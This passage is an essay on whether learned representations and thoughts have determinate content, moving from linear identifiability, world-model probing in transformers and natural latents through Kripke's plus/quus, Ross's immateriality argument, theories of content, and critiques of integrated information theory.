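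Under certain conditions, one can prove that representations agree. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and a model's assumptions allow only one value for it. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) proves an identifiability result for a large class of networks that includes typical language models. In these networks, the last layer turns the preceding text x into a list of numbers f(x), and each possible next word y has its own fixed list g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

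Pick any word y₀ for comparison, and let d(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). Then

log(P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)) = f(x) · d(y).

If a second network, with f* and d* in place of f and d, always gives the same probabilities, it follows that

f(x) · d(y) = f*(x) · d*(y) for every x and y.

This gives one linear equation for each word. If the words are numerous and varied enough, we can solve the equations to get f(x) = A f*(x), where A is a fixed table of numbers. A linear map therefore relates the two representations. If the second network's words are also varied enough, linear probes can read exactly the same properties from both.

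The theorem applies only to the last layer, so it is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that different components can produce the same answers. It also requires more words than there are numbers in f(x). The Othello network has 512 numbers in each layer and only 60 words, so its predictions determine at most a small part of its last layer. Because A can mix the numbers together, the theorem doesn't determine which properties are basic.

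Mixing also complicates attempts to discover the hidden causes of data. Suppose the data depend on two independent quantities that follow bell curves of equal width. If we plot the pair as a point and rotate the axes by any angle, we get two new quantities that are also independent and explain the data equally well. Researchers have proved uniqueness in many such cases by adding assumptions, for example that the quantities vary differently at different times. Méloux and colleagues caution that these assumptions may be unrealistic. Engineers who build a model can avoid the problem by deciding what its numbers should represent. Rosas and colleagues suggest choosing among equivalent models according to one's purpose. Peper and colleagues recommend training with labelled positions and speeds, when available, to align particular numbers with physical quantities.

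### World models in capable agents

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent achieves a wide enough range of goals, anyone can extract a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

For example, suppose we want to know how likely a robot's action is to open a door. We let the robot choose between two goals, opening the door with that action at most k times in 100 attempts or opening it more than k times. A capable robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice changes when k is about 30, the action must have about a 30% probability of opening the door. The estimate becomes more accurate with more attempts and more reliable agents. The method doesn't work for agents that can pursue only single-step goals.

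The theorem avoids having to infer beliefs and goals together, because the experimenter sets the goals and assumes that the agent pursues them competently. But it also assumes that the environment has a fixed list of states, which the agent can fully observe and the experimenter uses to describe the goals. The method therefore recovers the probabilities of moving between these states, but not how the agent itself divides up the world. If we had described the door as a series of brief door stages, we would have recovered the same probabilities for those stages.

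### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to explain why different observers should arrive at the same categories. They study latents, which are variables that an observer doesn't see directly but uses to explain what they do see. Suppose Alice and Bob each see two long series of tosses of the same coin, and agree about how likely every possible series is. Alice explains the tosses by the coin's bias. Her variable is what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent, because it meets two conditions:

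- Given the bias, knowing one series doesn't help to predict the other.
- Either series is enough to work out the bias, at least very nearly.

Bob may use different variables, but if they also explain why the two series are related (the first condition), Alice's bias must be a function of them.

The reason is fairly simple if we ignore the small errors. Once we know Bob's variables, the two series are independent. Either series is enough to reveal the bias, so if the bias could still vary, both series would vary with it and would not be independent. Bob's variables must therefore determine the bias. If they also meet the second condition, each set of variables determines the other.

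This is a strong result because it doesn't require Alice and Bob to have similar brains, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that it still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. But many useful variables don't meet the second condition. For example, neither the first fifteen moves of an Othello game nor the next fifteen are generally enough on their own to work out the position after thirty.

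The theorem also determines a variable only up to a relabelling of its values. If Alice thinks of rabbits and Bob thinks of rabbit stages, each can work out what the other believes, so their variables are equivalent under the theorem. Natural latents could therefore explain why people and machines often distinguish the same cases, but this would not show that their ontologies contain the same kinds of things.

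### Good predictions from the wrong map

Sometimes a network clearly lacks the world model one would expect it to have. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers had not learned the street map, even though they nearly always proposed possible turns.

The researchers tested this using the idea behind the canonical structure. If two routes lead to the same junction, the same directions should be possible from there, so a network with the right map should treat the routes alike. The transformers often failed to do so. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a transformer's directions, it included streets that don't exist and couldn't be built. Transformers trained on efficient routes also often got lost after an unexpected detour.

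They applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games did badly. This roughly matches the probe results, where the lowest error rates were 9.4% of squares for the championship network and 1.7% for the other. The agreement is encouraging because the probes use activations, while the tests use only predictions.

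In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, it didn't apply Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described its answers were wrong, and varied with the set of solar systems used. Newton's law explains the orbits simply and accurately, so an interpreter who looked only at the orbit predictions might well conclude that the transformer represents the law. The results of the further training give good reason to reject that conclusion, but they don't show what the transformer represents instead.

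## Whether thought is more determinate than any physical process

People are rarely unsure what they are thinking about, even though researchers are often unsure what a neural network represents. Someone who sees an animal on the lawn and thinks "there's a rabbit" doesn't seem to need an interpreter to know that the thought is about a rabbit and not a brief stage of one. If the physical facts are compatible with both readings, then either there is more to this person than the physical facts or the thought is less definite than it seems. Otherwise, the physical facts do determine what the thought is about, and philosophers have been considering too few of them.

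Much of this debate uses arithmetic, because the competing readings are easy to state exactly.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she meant a different function by "plus", which Kripke called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

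| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic tells a speaker that she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic is challenging her to name a fact about her past behaviour or her mind that makes it true that she meant plus. She may consult every such fact, since the sceptic isn't questioning her memory. If no fact makes it true that she meant plus in the past, none makes it true that she means plus now.

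Her past answers don't help, because plus and quus agree on all of them. She might say she learned a general method: count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the result. Kripke replied that she may have meant "quount" by "count", where to quount a heap is to count it unless someone made it from two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further rule for interpreting "count" uses more words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too.

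Kripke presented Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that he didn't endorse it. He called the conclusion that nobody ever means anything "insane and intolerable". The solution he found in Wittgenstein accepts that there are no facts of the kind the sceptic asked for, and tries to show that we can properly talk about meaning without them.

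### What someone would have answered

The most obvious candidate for the missing fact is a disposition. If someone had asked her yesterday for 68 + 57, she would have answered 125. Her dispositions are among the physical facts, so the physical facts rule out quus as Kripke first defined it. Kripke therefore redefined quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for her to add. She has no disposition to give the right sum when a number has so many digits that she would die before she finished reading them.

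Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that could never happen. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, she would give the sum if she could keep repeating the steps she uses for smaller numbers. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas she might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would credit her with that ability now.

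I think Blackburn's reply is better than this comparison suggests, because addition needs very little machinery. A serial adder receives two numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting with the units, and writes one digit of the answer at each step. It has two states, which record whether to carry a 1. Given 68 and 57, it adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. Then it adds 6, 5 and the carried 1, writes 2 and carries 1 again, which gives 125. The same two states work for numbers of any length. No machine that writes its answer this way could compute quus. If the numbers are 61 and 1, it receives the two 1s first and has to write the last digit of the answer before it receives the 6. For quus, that digit should be 5 if the 6 follows and 2 if no more digits follow, while for plus it is 2 in both cases.

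A table of how each state of an adder responds to each pair of digits therefore specifies addition, even for numbers nobody will ever add. But every real adder eventually breaks down, just as every coin counter reaches a highest count. The table describes the adder only while it is working, and something has to determine which of its responses count as breakdowns.

The same question arises for people. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and gives 28 as the sum of 19 and 19. If what he means depends only on what he is disposed to answer, then he is correctly computing a function for which 28 is the right answer, not making a mistake. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only normal situations count, in which nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with a person's thinking. In his view, someone means addition if she reliably gives the sum in nearly all normal situations.

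The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she could have this disposition, mean some quus-like function, and be getting the answers wrong. Warren can reply that this assumes what he denies, because on his theory meaning addition just is having that disposition. Smith is a harder case, since he forgets to carry even when sober and rested. Perhaps he would accept correction from a teacher, but then Warren has to explain why the disposition to accept correction should outweigh the disposition to write 28.

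Kripke also objected that dispositions concern what a speaker *will* answer, while meaning concerns what she *should* answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning is normative in this sense. Some hold that "125" can be the correct answer without anyone being obliged to give it. Lewis appealed instead to naturalness, arguing that quaddition is a worse candidate for what the speaker means because it is less natural than addition. But Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that applies to both physical properties and mathematical functions.

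### Ross's argument

The philosopher Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, drew a different lesson from Kripke's example. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, summarises the argument as follows:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring, and inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". Ross called such thinking determinate because what someone does on a single occasion excludes every incompatible function. A person who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22. Ross thought logic depends on this determinacy. A valid form of reasoning never leads from truths to a falsehood, so someone whose thought was indeterminate between a valid form and an invalid one would not be reasoning validly.

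Ross argued that a machine's outputs can never rule out all the rival functions. Two functions can agree for all even numbers and differ for some odd ones, so even an infinite list of outputs might not settle which one the machine computes. Another function he described gives x + y for the first 10⁴⁰ years and x + y + 1 after that. Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross concluded that it definitely doesn't add, and that it "adds the way puppets walk". People do add, so he inferred that their thinking can't be wholly physical, although he allowed that it might have a physical medium.

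### Whether physical processes are indeterminate

Feser (2013), replying to the critic Robert Oerter, presents Ross as claiming that there is no fact about which function a system computes, even given all of its physical properties. This is a stronger claim than that a list of outputs leaves the function open, which would only be a point about limited evidence.

Ross's examples don't establish this stronger claim. The laws that govern the gears of an adding machine don't depend on the date, so an intact machine would still give x + y after 10⁴⁰ years. Ross also suggested that the functions might differ only in what the machine would have done in other circumstances. But the laws also apply in those circumstances, which is why Chalmers could use them against Putnam's argument about the rock.

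Ross also applied his argument to nature. He accepted that there are general laws, but held that a stone falling in a vacuum fits some rival formula as well as it fits the usual one for falling bodies, since the two could differ only in cases that never occur. This seems to prove too much. If the laws determine how far the stone would have fallen in another second, a rival formula that gives a different distance is wrong about the stone. If they don't, physics leaves even the motion of stones undetermined, and thought is no longer a special case.

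The second premise is more plausible if it concerns breakdowns. An adding machine's physics determines that it will give sums while its gears mesh and nonsense once their teeth wear off. One could describe this as addition followed by a malfunction, or as the faultless computation of a very odd function. The machine's interior may not favour either description, but its designer's plans favour the first, and Millikan would say that natural selection provides a similar standard for brains. Ross could answer that plans are thoughts, whose content is in dispute. He can't say this about natural selection, but he could ask whether it ever favoured addition over a function that gave the same results in every case our ancestors met.

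### Whether thought is determinate

The other premise rests on our certainty that we add. Ross objected to the reply that people, too, only simulate addition, because there would then be no logic or pure mathematics. He also argued that the reply is self-defeating, because anyone who says that nobody really adds has to say what adding would be, and defining a function is itself an example of determinate thinking.

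Our certainty that we mean addition by "plus" is weaker evidence for determinate thought than it seems. If someone meant by "plus" a function that differs from addition only for numbers no one could ever write down, she would be just as sure that she meant plus, and would say so in the same words. Ross might reply that this example assumes meaning is determinate, because it contrasts her with someone who means addition. Those who deny that thought is determinate can avoid that assumption by saying that both descriptions fit the same person and that her certainty doesn't favour either.

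Mathematics doesn't obviously need more than this either. The validity of a form of argument depends on the form, and a mathematician can write down a definition and check each step of a proof against it. If "plus" were indeterminate only beyond the numbers anyone could reach, every calculation ever made would still be right or wrong. Ross would object that "every number" in the definition already has to mean *every* number, and there seems to be no neutral way to test whether it does.

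Even if both premises were true, it would remain unclear what makes an immaterial thought determinate. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is an irreducible state. He called it "desperate" because it leaves unexplained how a finite state of mind could exclude every quus-like reading. Making the state immaterial doesn't explain this either. Ross held that the whole function is present in a single act of thinking, but this restates what he wanted to explain.

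The argument that matters more for ontology appears in a footnote to Ross's 1992 article and has its own part in a later chapter, also called *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. Ross thought one could argue in the same way from the *content* of thought, which he took to be definite in a way that no physical process is. If he was right, the thought about the rabbit is about a rabbit and nothing else, even though no physical fact rules out its being about rabbit stages. Here it is easier to doubt that the thought is so definite. Most people have never considered whether rabbits are made up of stages, and it isn't obvious that anything in their minds has already answered the question.

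### Interpreting the interpreter

If a thermostat's state is about the room only because someone interprets it that way, that person must have a thought about the room. The thought is presumably a brain state. If it also has content only under an interpretation, a second person has to interpret the first, and a third the second. Lerchner tried to stop this regress by appealing to a living organism that needs no interpreter.

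Another option is for people to interpret one another. Claudine Verheggen, developing an argument of Davidson's, holds that nobody could have thoughts without having talked with someone else about the things around them both. She argues that a person becomes aware that they might be mistaken only through such conversation. This can't explain how content first arises, because the conversation already has to be about something. Verheggen accepts this and doubts that anyone can explain content in terms of something simpler.

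John McDowell rejects the assumption that starts the regress, which is that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can be about anything. Someone who understands the word "rabbit" doesn't first hear a noise and then assign it a meaning. This matches experience, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can still ask what makes some uses of the word correct and others incorrect.

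### Consciousness as the source of content

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that conscious experience has content by itself. When a red ball looks round and red to someone, it seems to them that something round and red is there, and no one has to interpret the experience before it can be accurate or inaccurate. They thought an exact duplicate of the person's experience would have this content even in a brain kept alive in a vat. On their view, Swampman could therefore see and think from the start, provided he was conscious.

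They held that thinking has a distinctive feel too. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" seems to feel different depending on whether one takes the relatives or the visits to be boring. Kripke had considered and rejected the idea that a special feeling makes someone mean addition by "plus". The feeling would have to determine the answer for every pair of numbers, and it is hard to see how it could.

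Adam Pautz gives consciousness a more limited role. On his view, sensory experience has content of its own, and a person's beliefs are the ones that make the best sense of that person, given their experiences and behaviour. Williams's theory is similar, but it starts from the functions of the senses rather than from conscious experience. On Pautz's view, two interpretations of a person's beliefs could still make equally good sense of that person.

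Both views stop the regress, but they leave open how content depends on physics. If a physical state determines an experience and the experience determines a content, then the physical state determines the content. We would still need to know why the physical state gives rise to that experience and not another.

### An ideal interpreter

The regress requires interpreters who actually exist. Davidson held that what a speaker means and believes is whatever a fully informed interpreter could find out. No such interpreter has to exist, just as a stone at the bottom of the sea can be visible without anyone there to see it. Lewis's fully informed interpreter, who knows all the physical facts about Karl, is also imaginary.

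If a person's beliefs are the ones that the best interpretation map assigns, the regress stops, because a map has no thoughts that need interpreting. A standard for ranking maps then replaces the interpreter. This standard must not depend on who applies it, which raises the earlier difficulties about whether rationality, simplicity or naturalness provides one. If several maps tie for best, thought is indeterminate to the extent that they differ. Davidson accepted such indeterminacy, but Ross could not, because his argument requires thought to be determinate.

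### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks that cognitive scientists can explain how a mechanism works without settling what it represents. One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which part of the visual system takes in the pattern of light intensities on the retina, smooths it, and calculates where brightness changes most sharply. Egan counts this mathematical description as part of the theory proper. Scientists also describe the mechanism as detecting edges, because sharp changes in brightness often occur at the edges of objects in our surroundings. Egan calls this second description a gloss. If the same mechanism worked in surroundings where such changes usually came from shadows, scientists might say that it detected shadows, although it would be doing the same calculation.

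In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan defends the view at book length, arguing that the internal structures we call representations are real and have effects, but that no special relation connects them to the things we say they represent. We choose the content that best connects the mechanism with whatever we want to explain. On this view, biologists who say the frog's cell signals flies and those who say it signals food need not be disagreeing about the frog.

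This fits the evidence from the frog and from neural networks well. But the mathematical description can't be a gloss too if it is to explain the mechanism, so Egan still needs a fact about which function a system computes. Shagrir's gate and Kripke's quus both give reason to doubt that there is one. The gloss is also something a scientist thinks or writes, and we can ask what makes those thoughts or words refer to edges rather than shadows.

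Egan could answer that this question calls for another gloss, for another purpose. Dennett would say that the scientist's beliefs are patterns in the scientist's behaviour, which exist whether or not anyone describes them. On both views, the regress is harmless because a mechanism or a pattern doesn't need an interpreter to exist. But both views also imply that a person's own thoughts have no more definite content than a gloss or a pattern can give them, however definite they may seem.

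### A structure that needs no observer

Integrated information theory (IIT) is an attempt to derive a definite experience from a system's own causes and effects. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues present its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023). They start with features they consider undeniable in every experience, such as that it is a single whole and that it is definite, containing what it contains and no more or less. They then look for physical systems with corresponding features.

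The theory selects a system in several steps:

1. Take a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, in their present states.
2. Work out how much these states reveal about the set's own previous and next states, treating all states as equally likely beforehand.
3. Divide the set into parts in every possible way, and find the division that makes the least difference to the result. This difference measures how far the set works as a whole.
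4. Compare the set with every other set that overlaps it. Only the set with the highest score is conscious.

Two units that each copy only their own previous state don't form a conscious whole, because separating them makes no difference. It does make a difference if each copies the other. The theory therefore depends on internal wiring as well as behaviour, unlike Kanai and Ma's canonical structure.

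The scores also depend on how one divides matter into units, how long a step lasts, and which differences count as different states. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that, under the theory, the right choices are the ones that give the highest scores, so none of them is left to an observer.

Once this has selected a set, proponents of the theory examine what each of its subsets reveals about the past and future of others, and how these causes and effects overlap. They identify the resulting cause–effect structure with the system's experience. The sum of the scores within this structure, called Φ, measures the amount of consciousness. To illustrate how structure could account for an experience, they argue that units connected in a grid give rise to an experience of space, because connected groups of units overlap in the same ways as regions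 of the visual field.

According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), "the feeling is the meaning", and a sight or sound only triggers meanings that the brain's connections have already determined. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) adds that in a well-adapted brain these meanings will match features of the environment. But Oscar and his double on Twin Earth have matching brains, so their experiences have the same meaning in this sense, although Oscar's thought is about water and his double's is about XYZ. So even if the theory is right about experience, this part of a thought's content depends on the thinker's surroundings.

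Because the theory requires that only the highest-scoring set is conscious, whether a group of neurons is conscious also depends on its surroundings. The group is not conscious if a larger group that includes it has a higher score. Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this conflicts with the theory's claim that consciousness is intrinsic to a system.

### Ties between causes

Integrated information theory can work without an observer only if its formulas give a single answer. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) reported that they sometimes don't, and Hanson and Walker's *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023) measured how often this happens in version 3.0 of the theory.

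Their simplest example is an AND gate and an OR gate, each of which receives the latest outputs of both. Suppose both now show 0. The AND gate would show 1 only if both gates had shown 1 a step earlier, so its present 0 excludes that possibility. Version 3.0 assigns this 0 a single cause, which may be the AND gate's own earlier state, the OR gate's, or both together. These give different probabilities for the earlier states of the pair, written here with the AND gate first:

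| Cause | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AND gate's earlier state | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The OR gate's earlier state | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Both earlier states | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The theory selects the cause with the highest score, but all three candidates score 1/6. The choice matters because later steps use the probabilities as well as the score. When Hanson and Walker worked through every tied option, they found 83 possible values of Φ for this pair of gates. Some were zero and some were positive, so the theory didn't determine whether the gates were conscious.

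They found 244 values, ranging from 0 to 0.83, for a three-part model of the cell cycle in yeast, for which earlier researchers had published a single value of 0.09. Only one of the ten published systems they examined had a unique value. The usual software had hidden the problem by selecting the largest of the tied causes or, if several were equally large, the first on its list.

None of the four remedies they discuss is satisfactory. Always choosing the largest cause, or always the smallest, fails when tied causes are the same size. Adding up the tied values gives a single number but discards the probabilities, which are supposed to determine what the experience is like. Ignoring tied causes makes Φ zero for the two gates, even though each clearly affects the other.

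Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common in larger systems, but they miscount the possible distributions. They say there are at most n² ways to distribute n equal units of probability among n states. With four units and four states, this would be 16, but the actual number is 35, and as n increases it soon far exceeds n². Whether ties are common in systems as large as a brain therefore remains open.

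In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues introduce a new measure of information, which they say is the only one consistent with their postulates, and calculate Φ by adding scores instead of comparing probabilities. The results for version 3.0 therefore don't automatically apply to version 4.0. A tie could still matter, because the structure includes overlaps between causes, and these overlaps depend on which cause one selects.

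### Systems with memory

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, raised three further problems for version 3.0. The first is that version 3.0 used a measure of the distance between states, but for units with more than two states there are several such measures and no reason to prefer one. The new measure in version 4.0 is meant to remove this kind of choice. The second is that many physical quantities, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, vary continuously and have no exact limits. The third is that many systems have memory.

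Treating all states as equally likely makes sense for a gate with two states, but not for a quantity that could have any value, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range.

Memory is a problem for the theory when a description leaves out something that affects what happens next. In an example from Barrett and Mediano, a quantity goes up or down by 1 at each step, with equal chances, and we record only whether it is above some threshold. It has an even chance of still being above after the next step if it is exactly 1 above now, but is certain to be if it is 2 or more above. So knowing only that the quantity is above the threshold doesn't determine a probability for the next step. That depends on how far above it is, and its past may be our only clue to that. The theory needs such a probability for every way of describing a system, because it has to compare them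 all.

Excluding the descriptions for which the probabilities are undefined might exclude the ones the theory was meant for, because brains have memory under most of the descriptions that neuroscientists use. Barrett and colleagues maintain that the problem also affects version 4.0, and that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Researchers have measured only rough stand-ins in people, such as how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. This response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, but other theories of consciousness can explain that too.

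Barrett and Mediano distinguish these problems from the difficulty of the calculation. A system could have a definite highest score even if finding it took longer than anyone could wait. Its experience would then be determined, though no one could work out what it was. An undefined probability is worse, because there is no score to find. Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the theory in terms of continuous fields, such as the brain's electromagnetic field, but don't know whether this can succeed. They add that the theory's defenders would then have to prove that no other formula fits the same axioms.
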